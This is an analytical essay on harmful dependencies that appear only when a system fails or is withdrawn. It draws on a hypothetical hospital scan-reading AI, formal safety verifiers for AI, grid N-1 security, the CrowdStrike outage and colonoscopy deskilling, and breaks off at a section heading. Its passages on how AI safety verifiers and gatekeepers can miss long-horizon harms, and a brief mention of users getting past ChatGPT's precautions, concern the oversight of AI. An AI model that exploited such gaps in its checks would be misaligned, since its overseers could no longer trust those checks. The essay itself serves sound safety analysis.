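# AI dependencies that do harm only when the system fails or is withdrawn

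## What a safety verifier checks, and why dependency can escape it

People and institutions come to depend on automated systems that work well, and this dependency may do no harm for years. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to check emergency head scans for bleeding in the brain. The system works faster than the night-shift doctors and misses fewer bleeds. Within a year the doctors have stopped reading scans and only sign off the results. After four years the newest doctors have never read a scan alone, and the hospital no longer pays a radiologist to be on call.

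None of the figures the hospital collects shows a problem. Patients wait less, and fewer of them go home with a missed bleed. The staff have become worse at reading scans without the system, but the hospital doesn't measure this because the system reads every scan. Then the system is unavailable for a week. The hospital can still scan the patients in its queue, but hardly anyone there can interpret the images, and its patients are worse off than those of a neighbouring hospital that never bought the system.

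Withdrawal means the end of a system's service for any reason: it breaks down, its owner removes it, or its supplier refuses to go on. A dependency is a state in which withdrawal would leave people worse off than they would be had they never used the system. The comparison with never having used it is the important part. Losing any useful tool hurts, but a hospital that loses its scan reader and falls back to its old standard has only lost a benefit. It had a dependency if the old standard has gone too. (Whether the dependency was a bad bargain is another matter. Four good years may outweigh one bad week.)

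Part of the loss exists before anything fails. Suppose that two of the hospital's fifteen doctors can still read a scan unaided, and that training another takes eight months. Those facts already limit what the hospital could save after a withdrawal, even if one never happens. A fact about the current state that limits later recovery in this way is a present commitment. Anyone could count the two doctors today, before any withdrawal.

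So a manager could find this dependency with a questionnaire, but it is much less clear that a safety verifier could. A safety verifier is a procedure that checks an AI system against a mathematical model of the world. Some researchers want to use one to protect people from powerful AI systems.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals in their position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Guaranteed safe AI requires a system to have a quantitative safety guarantee. The paper argues that testing alone cannot provide one, because testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

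The guarantee comes from three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions change the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. For the hospital, the world model might describe patients, scans and the system's error rates, and the specification might allow one missed bleed in a thousand.

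An appendix to the paper gives formal definitions. A policy is a rule that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action. A world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. It returns a set because nobody can defend a single distribution for some things, such as what a tired doctor will do. A safety specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier takes the same pair and computes that number, or a range for it. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies within a permissible set.

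Nothing in this definition fixes how far ahead the specification must look. Nor does it fix what belongs in a "state of the world", beyond a requirement that the model cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Whoever builds the guarantee decides both. (A further appendix defines harm causally, by comparing an outcome with a default, and for a dependency the choice of default is a problem of its own.)

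Nobody has yet built such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI agent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues called it an open question whether and how anyone could carry out the programme. Bengio was also a co-author of the original paper. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantitative and formal verification among the field's priorities, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

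*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on large language models and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task. The most mature technique, monitoring the agent as it runs, covers single steps or short horizons. Writing the specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated plain English into a formal planning language only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. In another study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, so the percentages could change substantially. The lack of any whole-task guarantee across the 38 studies seems more reliable.

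Funding has also shifted. Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifying gatekeeper. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explained that frontier models had exceeded his expectations and that ARIA had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now focuses on tools for formal verification, with cybersecurity as the first application.

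A verified firewall is a sensible place to start, and few people will lose skills by relying on one. But Ammann's list of possible later applications includes energy dispatch and patient triage, where staff have skills to lose. Researchers are also trying to widen the range of things a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn world models which formal tools can analyse. If any of this works, verifiers will be used in the settings where dependencies form.

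### Why guarantees cover short horizons

The horizon of a guarantee is the length of future time that it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest reason for keeping it short in a footnote. Suppose that the verifier has proved that a policy meets its specification for *n* steps, relative to the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step. Then the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

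(1 − *e*)^*n*.

The multiplication treats *e* as the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has made no errors before it. If the model errs once in a thousand steps (*e* = 0.001), the guarantee holds with a probability of about 90% at 100 steps and 37% at 1,000. If a step is one day, the probability falls to 23% over the hospital's four years. For the probability to stay at 90% over 1,000 steps, the model must err only about once in 9,500 steps.

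These figures are lower bounds. The real chance of safety may be far higher than 37%, because a world model can be wrong about something harmless, but a regulator who wanted a guarantee could rely only on the 37%.

The bound also takes the error rate *e* as given, though it may well grow with time. People adapt to the systems around them, so the hospital's doctors in year four no longer behave like the doctors modelled in year one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which can invalidate a safety assessment based on their earlier behaviour. They advise assuming that powerful AI will create situations its designers had no data on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, adds that errors can accumulate over a simulated sequence of events,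 and that a planner searching for good outcomes tends to pick actions whose results the model predicts too favourably.

A perfect model would not solve this problem either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that may read a program and run it for any length of time, but may accept only finite evidence that a machine can check. Suppose a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or refuted. The paper proves that no checkable rulebook can admit every program that never performs the forbidden action while rejecting every program that does.

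A time limit makes every such requirement checkable, but on some programs a checker that is always correct must run for about as long as the limit itself. This is a worst-case result, and Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. The theorem rules out a general method, but engineers do prove that particular systems will never do particular things. The theorem is therefore a weaker reason for short horizons than the compounding of model errors.

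Dalrymple and colleagues propose working within this limit by deploying a system for a finite period at a time. If the system fails verification for the next period, it shuts down or moves to a safe mode. Shorter periods also make verification easier. Some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, cannot simply be switched off, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring things to a safe state.

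If the hospital runs on thirty-day guarantees, the verifier renews the guarantee nearly fifty times over four years, and each one is true. Then a renewal fails and the system shuts down as designed, so the safety scheme itself causes the withdrawal. Ammann describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together, which makes good sense when the backup is software. Here the backup is the hospital's staff, and doctors who do not practise get worse. An operator who knows this has a strong reason to renew on weak evidence, because stopping has become the dangerous option.

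Short horizons were partly a choice, since Dalrymple's earlier plans aimed to prevent catastrophe for long enough to find something better. *Safety First*, a forum post that collects statements of those plans, quotes his explanation from April 2023. In it, he is optimistic about conditions that would ensure safety "for a few weeks", which is less time than hospitals keep their equipment, but he warns that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

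This difficulty came up in an online discussion of Dalrymple's proposal. A critic feared that a system told to be cautious under many possible specifications would either do nothing or hold the world to whichever path those specifications rate least harmful. Dalrymple thought the system was more likely to do nothing. To guard against the second failure, he suggested an objective that penalises changes beyond those the goal requires and, as a fail-safe, time-bounded utility functions, which score outcomes only up to a set date. A system scored this way has no reason to lock in what happens after that date. The critic then asked whether the time bound also removes any guarantee that later outcomes will be acceptable.

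On its own, a time bound lets dependency escape the verifier, because it removes the penalty for damaging the distant future along with the reward for controlling it. If the system is scored over thirty days, an action that leaves doctors unable to read scans in year four carries no penalty unless the specification also restricts the state in which the thirty days may end. Control engineers call the set of permitted end states a terminal safe set.

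### Late harm and missing variables

A verifier can therefore miss the hospital's dependency even if the world model is complete, tracking every doctor's skill and accurately describing how it fades. If the specification counts missed bleeds over thirty days, the verifier works out the chance that the system stops within those thirty days and what would follow, and the answer may be acceptably small every time. If the chance of a withdrawal is 0.5% in each period, the chance of at least one over ten years is about 46%, but each guarantee covers only thirty days and the harm comes later. Each renewal starts from the state that the last period left behind, with the doctors a little less practised, and the verifier never adds up the decline across renewals.

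A longer horizon would help in that case, but not if the world model has no variable for the skill that the hospital's doctors are losing. If the model includes only patients, scans and machines, it represents the hospital in year one and the hospital in year four as the same state, and no calculation on that model can distinguish them.

This omission is easy to make because some learned models keep only what helps with the task. Wang and colleagues distinguish what a model needs for its task from what it needs for safety, since two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that matters for choosing a safe action. While the system reads every scan, the doctors' unaided skill affects no outcome in the hospital's records, so a model trained on those records can predict them perfectly without representing that skill.

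Bengio and colleagues have the most developed answer to uncertainty about the world model, which is to act more cautiously. They consider a set of theories of the world, one of them correct. If nobody knows which, the safe course is to act on the theory that predicts the most harm, after weighting each by how plausible it is given the data. From this they derive upper bounds on the true probability of harm, which a verifier could use to reject an action as it comes up. But the bounds hold only if the true theory had some weight from the start. If none of the theories takes doctors' skill into account, none will predict harm from losing it. The method also needs data that carry information about harm, and the hospital's records contain none about this kind of harm until the week the system stops.

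Dalrymple and colleagues could fairly reply that their definition already requires the model to cover every relevant future effect, so a model that omits skill doesn't meet it. That is true, but someone has to notice the omission. The requirement also applies only to effects relevant to the specification, and skill looks nearly irrelevant to a specification about missed bleeds over thirty days.

The two doctors and the eight months of training are present commitments, so a verifier could check them within a one-day horizon without forecasting when the system will fail, provided that the world model includes them and the specification sets a limit on them. This works for a real dependency only if there was already something a verifier could have checked when the dependency formed, and if someone building the world model would have known to include it.

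## Electricity grids: testing today for the loss of one component

Every few minutes, software in grid control rooms calculates what would happen if a power line or generator that is running normally failed. If the result would be an overload or a collapse, operators have to act before anything fails.

Engineers call the rule behind this check N-1, because a grid of N components must keep working after losing any one of them. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets out the rule for transmission grids in the EU. It calls the possible loss of a component a "contingency". After a contingency, the elements still in operation must be "capable of accommodating the new operational situation without violating operational security limits". Those limits are the currents and voltages each operator sets as safe for its equipment.

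The grid has to be ready before the loss because there may be no time to react afterwards. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains why. Generators must produce electricity at the instant people use it, and operators generally can't direct its flow as they could direct water with a valve. Electricity flows along every available path, with more taking the paths of lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). When a line fails, its power therefore moves to the remaining lines immediately. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and if it touches a tree, it short-circuits and goes out of service too.

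### Two lines into a city

Suppose two identical lines feed a city, and each can safely carry 80 MW. At a demand of 70 MW, each line carries 35 MW. If one fails, the other carries all 70 MW, which is within its limit.

Demand then grows to 100 MW. Each line carries 50 MW, well below its limit, and nobody in the city notices any difference. But if one line fails, the other has to carry 100 MW. Unless someone quickly cuts demand or adds another source of power, the second line shuts off too and the whole city loses power. The grid became insecure when demand passed 80 MW, and the operator had to act then, even though the meters on the lines would show no overload until demand passed 160 MW.

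This is a dependency in the same sense as the hospital's. If the city had never built the second line, it would have had to keep its demand below 80 MW, and it would still have power. Because it built the line and came to rely on it, losing the line can cut off all of the city's power.

N-1 is expensive, since the city may use only half of the 160 MW it has paid for. Larger grids waste less, and with five such lines sharing the load equally, the operator could use 320 MW out of 400. Real lines don't share equally, though, so the operator has to calculate the flows for each possible loss instead of just adding up the spare capacity. For example, if two lines remain after a failure and one has half the impedance of the other, the lower-impedance line takes two-thirds of the power. At a demand of 140 MW, it would carry 93 MW and exceed its 80 MW limit, even though the two lines together could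 carry 160 MW.

When the city needs 100 MW, the operator can run a 20 MW generator inside it, so that the lines bring in only 80 MW. The European Commission also lets operators keep such a remedy in reserve. If a line can tolerate 100 MW for fifteen minutes and the generator can start in ten, the operator may leave the generator off, provided that it is ready. If the generator breaks down, the city becomes insecure again, even though the flow on the lines hasn't changed.

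The regulation gives names to these conditions:

| State | Condition | The two-line city |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Within limits now, and after any listed loss once remedies have taken effect | Demand of 70 MW, or 100 MW with the generator ready |
| Alert | Within limits now, but at least one listed loss would break a limit despite the remedies | Demand of 100 MW and no remedy fast enough |
| Emergency | At least one limit already broken | Demand of 100 MW, all of it on one line |

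EU operators don't have to meet N-1 where the consequences would stay local, unless their government decides otherwise, so the example assumes that trouble in this city could spread. A grid can also enter the alert state in other ways, for example if the operator's reserve capacity falls by more than 20% for over half an hour and nothing can make up the difference, even if every customer still has power.

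### How a control room runs the test

The procedure, called contingency analysis, starts with the present state of the grid. Sensors report flows, voltages and switch positions. Some readings will be missing or wrong, so a program called a state estimator combines the data into one consistent estimate.

The operator also needs a list of losses, or contingencies, to test. Under the EU regulation, each operator classifies contingencies as ordinary, exceptional or out-of-range. An exceptional contingency is the loss of several components at once from a common cause. The operator lists it if its impact would be high, or if the weather or operating conditions have made it much more likely. The list also covers equipment in neighbouring grids whose failure could cause problems in the operator's own grid.

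The software then removes each listed component from its model of the grid, recalculates the flows and voltages, and compares them with the limits. If a loss would break a limit, the operators can change the output of generators, adjust transformers, switch lines in or out, or, if nothing else works, disconnect customers.

EU operators must run this analysis at least every fifteen minutes. In North America, *Transmission Operations*, a standard from NERC, which sets the continent's grid reliability rules, requires a "Real-time Assessment" at least every thirty minutes. *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), a guide from ReliabilityFirst, a regional US reliability body, stresses that a person makes this assessment, using the output of the state estimator and the contingency software. The software itself typically runs every five or ten minutes, according to *Review of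 the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American electricity research institute.

A grid that meets N-1 survives the loss of one component but may have no margin left for another. Operators must then find the new worst contingency and prepare for it. The North American policy in force in 2003 gave them at most thirty minutes. The EU regulation requires a return to the normal state "as soon as possible" and suspends N-1 while operators prepare and apply the remedy. A second failure during that time could bring the grid down, so the rule relies on operators restoring the margin before another component fails.

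### August 2003: nobody knew the state of the grid

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the north-eastern United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the grid of the power company FirstEnergy.

N-1 was already the rule there. FirstEnergy also had software for state estimation and contingency analysis, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that its staff did not use it to assess the grid that afternoon. Their alarm system also failed, producing no new alarms after 14:14. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than ninety minutes passed before the operators began to suspect a fault. They had no backup tool to show them the condition of their lines.

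In the hour after 15:05, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines failed. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, but the company did not respond because it lacked the information to see that it needed to. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was supposed to monitor the region, but its state estimator had no live data for one line belonging to another Ohio utility, and it was using out-of-date data to monitor key routes. MISO therefore missed an N-1 violation in FirstEnergy's grid. Shortly after 16:10, the failures spread across the north-east within minutes.

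Contingency analysis assumes that operators know the present state of their grid, and this assumption failed. The mathematics was sound, but nobody was applying it to the grid as it was at 15:30. The model's limits were also wrong, because a line can carry its rated power only if it has room to sag, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow under its lines. The trees caused all three failures, but testing for single losses treats such failures as separate events. Failures shared by many users at once raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

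FirstEnergy had time to disconnect some of its demand before the blackout spread. Alison Silverstein, one of the investigators, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* that the trouble would have stayed in Ohio if the company had disconnected 1,500 MW. This is her judgement about a hypothetical, but 1,500 MW is only about 2% of the 61,800 MW that the blackout affected.

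Operators have come to depend on the software that checks their grid, and current rules treat its loss as a danger in itself. If an EU operator's monitoring or analysis tools fail for more than thirty minutes, its grid is in the emergency state, even if every line is working. North American operators must tell their neighbours about monitoring failures of that length, and must test the backup for their data links every ninety days. NERC has issued guidance on how to assess the grid when the contingency software, or the whole energy management system, is down.

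### April 2025: the grid had passed

A grid can also collapse after passing the test. On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the operators' joint calculations had shown that the system was N-1 secure throughout that morning.

The problem was excessive voltage. Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating current that builds up electric and magnetic fields in equipment. When a generator disconnects, the voltage rises, and more generators may disconnect to avoid damage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 MW nineteen seconds later, and 928 MW one second after that. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links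 to France and Morocco. All of this took 24 seconds, too fast for software that runs every five minutes.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said its daily calculations assumed that all generators would meet their legal obligations. The expert panel found that some conventional generators had not absorbed reactive power as required, and that many protection settings deviated from the rules or did not suit the system's needs. Many renewable plants were operating in a mode that did not respond to voltage.

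Red Eléctrica has an interest in this explanation. EPRI's review, which the electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, gives more weight to planning. It notes that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025, and that one had dropped out the night before and wasn't replaced. The panel names no single cause and assigns no liability. But even Red Eléctrica's own account shows a weakness in the test. The model included machines that other companies owned and configured, and was based on what those machines were supposed to do.

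### What makes the test possible

Once a loss is on the list, N-1 needs no estimate of how likely it is, because the simulation assumes that the component is already out of service. The hospital's verifier could approve one thirty-day period after another because a withdrawal was unlikely in any of them, but the operator of the two-line city can't use that reasoning to justify 100 MW, even if its lines fail only once in twenty years. Probability does matter earlier, when operators decide what to put on the list, and they don't simulate losses that they dismiss as too unlikely.

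The test also doesn't require operators to forecast far ahead when the city's demand will pass 80 MW, because the software will detect this the next time it runs. The method works as long as operators can measure the grid's current state, which FirstEnergy's operators could not do.

Operators have to keep the list of losses they test short enough to work through. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs, which helps to explain why most operators test pairs only in special cases. The Task Force's examples of these cases are densely populated cities, and lines on a shared structure that one lightning strike could disable.

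The physics behind the grid test is the hardest part to reproduce in a hospital. Grid operators can use known equations to calculate how power will flow after a component is lost, given the impedances and the demand. A hospital can count the doctors who still read scans without AI, but it would need a model of human performance to predict how they would cope with a full queue. Even in Spain, the calculations were wrong where they depended on how other companies behaved.

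Remedies also take much longer in a hospital. Grid operators can often leave the alert state within half an hour by starting a generator or moving power to other lines, so a warning at 80 MW comes early enough. The hospital needs eight months to train a doctor. If it waits to start training until one more resignation would leave it unable to cope, it will remain that vulnerable for most of a year, so its limit has to allow for the doctors it may lose during that time.

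## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024: one component shared by many organisations

On 19 July 2024, a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike distributed the file for only 78 minutes, but airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres around the world lost computers that day. An organisation whose computers fail can usually get help from neighbouring organisations and outside technicians, but this time many of those organisations had lost computers too, and they all needed the same technicians.

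CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect and block more than an ordinary program can. An error there can crash the whole computer.

### The file that passed its check

Customers choose when to install new versions of the Falcon program. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends them small data files that describe new patterns of suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one of these files.

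In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of pattern for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because the early files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to look it up. The file of 19 July required a particular value, so the program looked for a 21st input, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

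CrowdStrike had software to check such files before release, but it checked the new file against the definition, which wrongly specified 21 inputs, so the file passed. A safety verifier with a wrong world model could fail in the same way, and if many organisations used that verifier, it could let the same bad action through in all of them.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company also relied on a stress test from March and on four earlier files of the same type that had worked. It did not release the new file in stages. A staged release would have exposed the fault on a few machines first.

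### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were all Macs and Linux machines. A crashed computer had to start up and connect to the internet before it could receive the corrected file, but Windows loads CrowdStrike's driver early in start-up, so many machines crashed again before they could connect. Some recovered after several restarts.

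Someone had to repair the rest. Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* lists the steps. The person doing the repair had to turn the computer off and on, start it in safe mode, enter a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, and find and delete the file. Microsoft soon offered a USB tool that automated most of this, but someone still had to take it to each machine. At fifteen minutes each, repairing the 37,000 computers that crashed at Delta Air Lines would take 9,250 hours of work.

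CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on 22 July. It reported that over 97% of its Windows sensors (the copies of Falcon on customers' machines) were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so much more than 3% of the crashed machines may still have been out of service on 24 July.

Bitkom's *CrowdStrike* (2024) surveyed 331 German firms affected by the outage. Firms whose own computers failed took two days on average to fix everything, and a fifth took three days or more. The repair took an average of 422 person-hours, and 1,394 in firms with at least 2,000 employees, though 43% gave no figure. The sample isn't representative, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

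Three-quarters of directly affected firms fixed the problem without outside help. Only 9% had help from CrowdStrike and 4% from Microsoft. Some may not have needed help, but little was available. Microsoft said in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it had deployed hundreds of engineers, but even a thousand would have had 8,500 computers each to fix.

### Airlines, hospitals and emergency lines

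*Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, describes the outage as potentially one of the largest IT outages in history and reports that it grounded flights and interrupted critical hospital care. Most US airlines recovered within days. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while United cancelled nearly 1,500, according to Fortune (2024).

*Delta expects $380 million in lost sales from the CrowdStrike outage* (Schlangenstein, 2024) reports that Delta blamed the delay on a system that processes changes to flights and crews. Planes and crews were in the wrong places, so restoring the computers wasn't enough to restore the service. Delta's lawyer said that about 60% of its most important applications, including backup systems, depended on Windows and CrowdStrike. He had reason to stress this because he was pursuing a claim against both suppliers. Both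 said that Delta had declined or ignored their offers of help. Still, a backup that contains the same faulty component is likely to fail along with the system it should replace.

The outage affected some emergency call centres more than others. In Phoenix and Portland, callers could still reach 911, and staff could still do their job by recording the details by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). In Alaska and in Middletown, Ohio, 911 calls themselves failed, and the authorities had to publish other numbers, which worked only because the telephone networks were still running.

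### Why each decision to install looked safe

Security software reduces a real risk. Cho, Humphreys and colleagues (2024), in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, mention an attack on the American company Change Healthcare in February 2024, and data breaches that may have affected about 165 customers of the data company Snowflake. CrowdStrike says that it learns about new attacks from tens of thousands of organisations. If so, having more customers makes the product better for each of them, but also means that more of them are disrupted at once when it fails.

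Customers could run Falcon one or two versions behind the latest, so that others would find any faults first. But this setting didn't apply to the data files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. Customers could also write an emergency plan. In Bitkom's survey, 62% of firms had one, and most of those said it had worked well or fairly well.

It was much harder for a customer to judge how many of its suppliers and neighbours used the same product, though CrowdStrike did advertise that its customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* adds 43 of the 50 US states. A buyer would probably have found this reassuring. The number of machines would not have looked worrying either, since the crash affected less than 1% of Windows computers. Microsoft attributes the scale of the disruption to CrowdStrike's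 use by many organisations that run critical services.

### Ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals in a region each treat 70 emergency patients a day and could treat 100. Each has a 2% chance per year of a cyberattack that closes it for a day. A security product would prevent the attacks but has a 1% chance per year of failing and closing every hospital that uses it.

Each hospital checks whether to buy the product. Its own risk of closing would fall by half. If it did close, its 70 patients could go to the other nine hospitals, which have 270 spare places between them. The check passes, and it passes for all ten hospitals in turn. But the result for the region depends on how many of them buy:

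| Hospitals using the product | Patients to divert if it fails | Spare places elsewhere | Patients with no place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 270 | 0 |
| 3 | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| 4 | 280 | 180 | 100 |
| 7 | 490 | 90 | 400 |
| 10 | 700 | 0 | 700 |

If all ten hospitals buy the product, the expected number of closures in the region halves, from 0.2 a year to 0.1. But there is now a 1% chance each year that all ten will close on the same day, whereas before, even four would almost never have done so, provided that the attacks were independent. A single hospital can use the product without becoming dependent on it, because its patients can go elsewhere. The region becomes dependent once a fourth hospital buys it, and nobody could see this from any single hospital's records.

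Even a hospital that knew about the others could do little alone. If nine had bought the product and the tenth refused, the tenth would keep its higher risk of attack and, when the product failed, would have 30 spare places for 630 patients.

Real hospitals don't close completely when their computers crash, so these numbers exaggerate the harm. The example also leaves out shared suppliers, which can spread the harm to organisations that don't use the product. In Bitkom's survey, 48% of firms suffered because a supplier, customer or business partner was affected.

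### When the shared component is a cloud service

The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud service had a separate outage the day before. A cloud provider runs the shared component on its own computers, so it can often fix a fault once for all its customers, without anyone having to visit millions of machines. But the customers can't send their own technicians to fix it.

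In another Bitkom survey, representative of German firms with at least 20 employees, 9% said they would have to stop work immediately if their cloud services failed, and another 37% said they would have to stop later. Cloud users estimated that they could continue for 78 hours on average. A firm that could continue for three days if it alone lost its cloud services may have to stop sooner if its suppliers lose the same services.

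### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and the checker, and changed the program so that a missing input would no longer crash Windows. It also began releasing data files in stages and let customers control when they received them. If a new file went to three of the ten hospitals first, the region could cope with a crash and CrowdStrike could stop the release. With staged releases, all ten hospitals could keep the product and be protected from bad updates, but not from a supplier that ends its service for everyone at once.

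The official response was more modest. Germany's federal IT security office (BSI) announced talks with CrowdStrike, Microsoft and other software companies on preventing a repeat, in *After global IT outages* (2024). A US House subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive in September. The Congressional Research Service listed further options for Congress, such as minimum standards for testing updates, but noted that the federal communications regulator has limited authority over IT suppliers.

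Microsoft has been adding ways for security products to work outside the kernel, where a crash is less likely to stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that significant work remained before a robust security product could work without a kernel driver.

Few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. By September, 4% of the firms in Bitkom's survey had changed their security supplier and another 6% planned to. CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, while Delta put its losses at $500 million. If the lawyers were right, CrowdStrike also had limited financial reason to worry about the total harm.

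### Keeping a running account

A verifier that approves actions one at a time would make the same mistake as the ten hospitals. For each purchase, it would calculate that the other hospitals could take the patients, and so it would approve all ten. To avoid this, it needs to track how many users rely on each component and how much capacity would remain if they all lost it at once. It could then approve three purchases and stop at the fourth, even though the fourth hospital is just like the first. A short horizon would be enough, because the number of users is a present commitment.

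Someone has to collect that number, since a verifier working for one hospital can't normally see what the others have bought. The EU already makes banks report their IT suppliers to regulators. The register must also be up to date. If ten verifiers consulted last week's register on the same morning, each would find no users and approve.

It is hard to decide what counts as the same component. If two hospitals ran Falcon on different operating systems, their computers would not have crashed together in July 2024, but those of a hospital and its backup provider might have. A register of contracts would miss both facts. An account of shared dependencies needs to record which components would fail together, including those inside backups and suppliers' systems.

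Limiting the product to three of the ten hospitals leaves the other seven with their 2% risk of attack, so the region can expect 0.17 closures a year instead of 0.1. In return, patients will almost always have another hospital to go to. If a second product performed equally well and failed independently, three more hospitals could use it, and the region would give up less protection.

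## AI-assisted colonoscopy in Poland: doctors' skill when working without the AI

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland began using an AI system that helps doctors find growths in the bowel. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. Researchers therefore had a record that most hospitals lack of how doctors performed without the AI once they were used to having it. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% on the days without it afterwards.

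Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) published these figures in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They believed theirs was the first study to suggest that using AI might make doctors worse at something that matters to patients. Two other studies have since found no such loss, so the result is far from settled.

### What the detection rate measures

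In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Removing them prevents the cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor missed in a particular patient, but over hundreds of similar patients, a doctor with a low detection rate is probably missing more than one with a high rate. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. About a quarter of endoscopists (the doctors who do these examinations) have rates below the recommended level. The AI system analyses the camera image and marks possible growths on the screen. In 20 randomised trials, such systems raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points.

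The rate is a crude measure, since a patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with five large ones.

### Nineteen experienced doctors

Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The system switched on and off automatically according to the date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients.

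The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The results were:

| Examinations | Number | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which would mean finding adenomas in 60 fewer people per 1,000 patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, puts the relative fall at about 21%. The rate fell at all four centres, but much more at the two with the highest starting rates, one of which went from 39.7% to about 28%.

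Before their centres had any AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. After it arrived, the same doctors found them in 22.4% of patients when working without the AI and 25.3% when working with it. Comparing only the two later figures would make the AI seem to help, but detection with the AI was still lower than before it arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials arises in the same way, because doctors in the comparison group may also have grown used to AI.

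If the AI caused the fall, the centres had become dependent on it within about three months.

### Other possible causes

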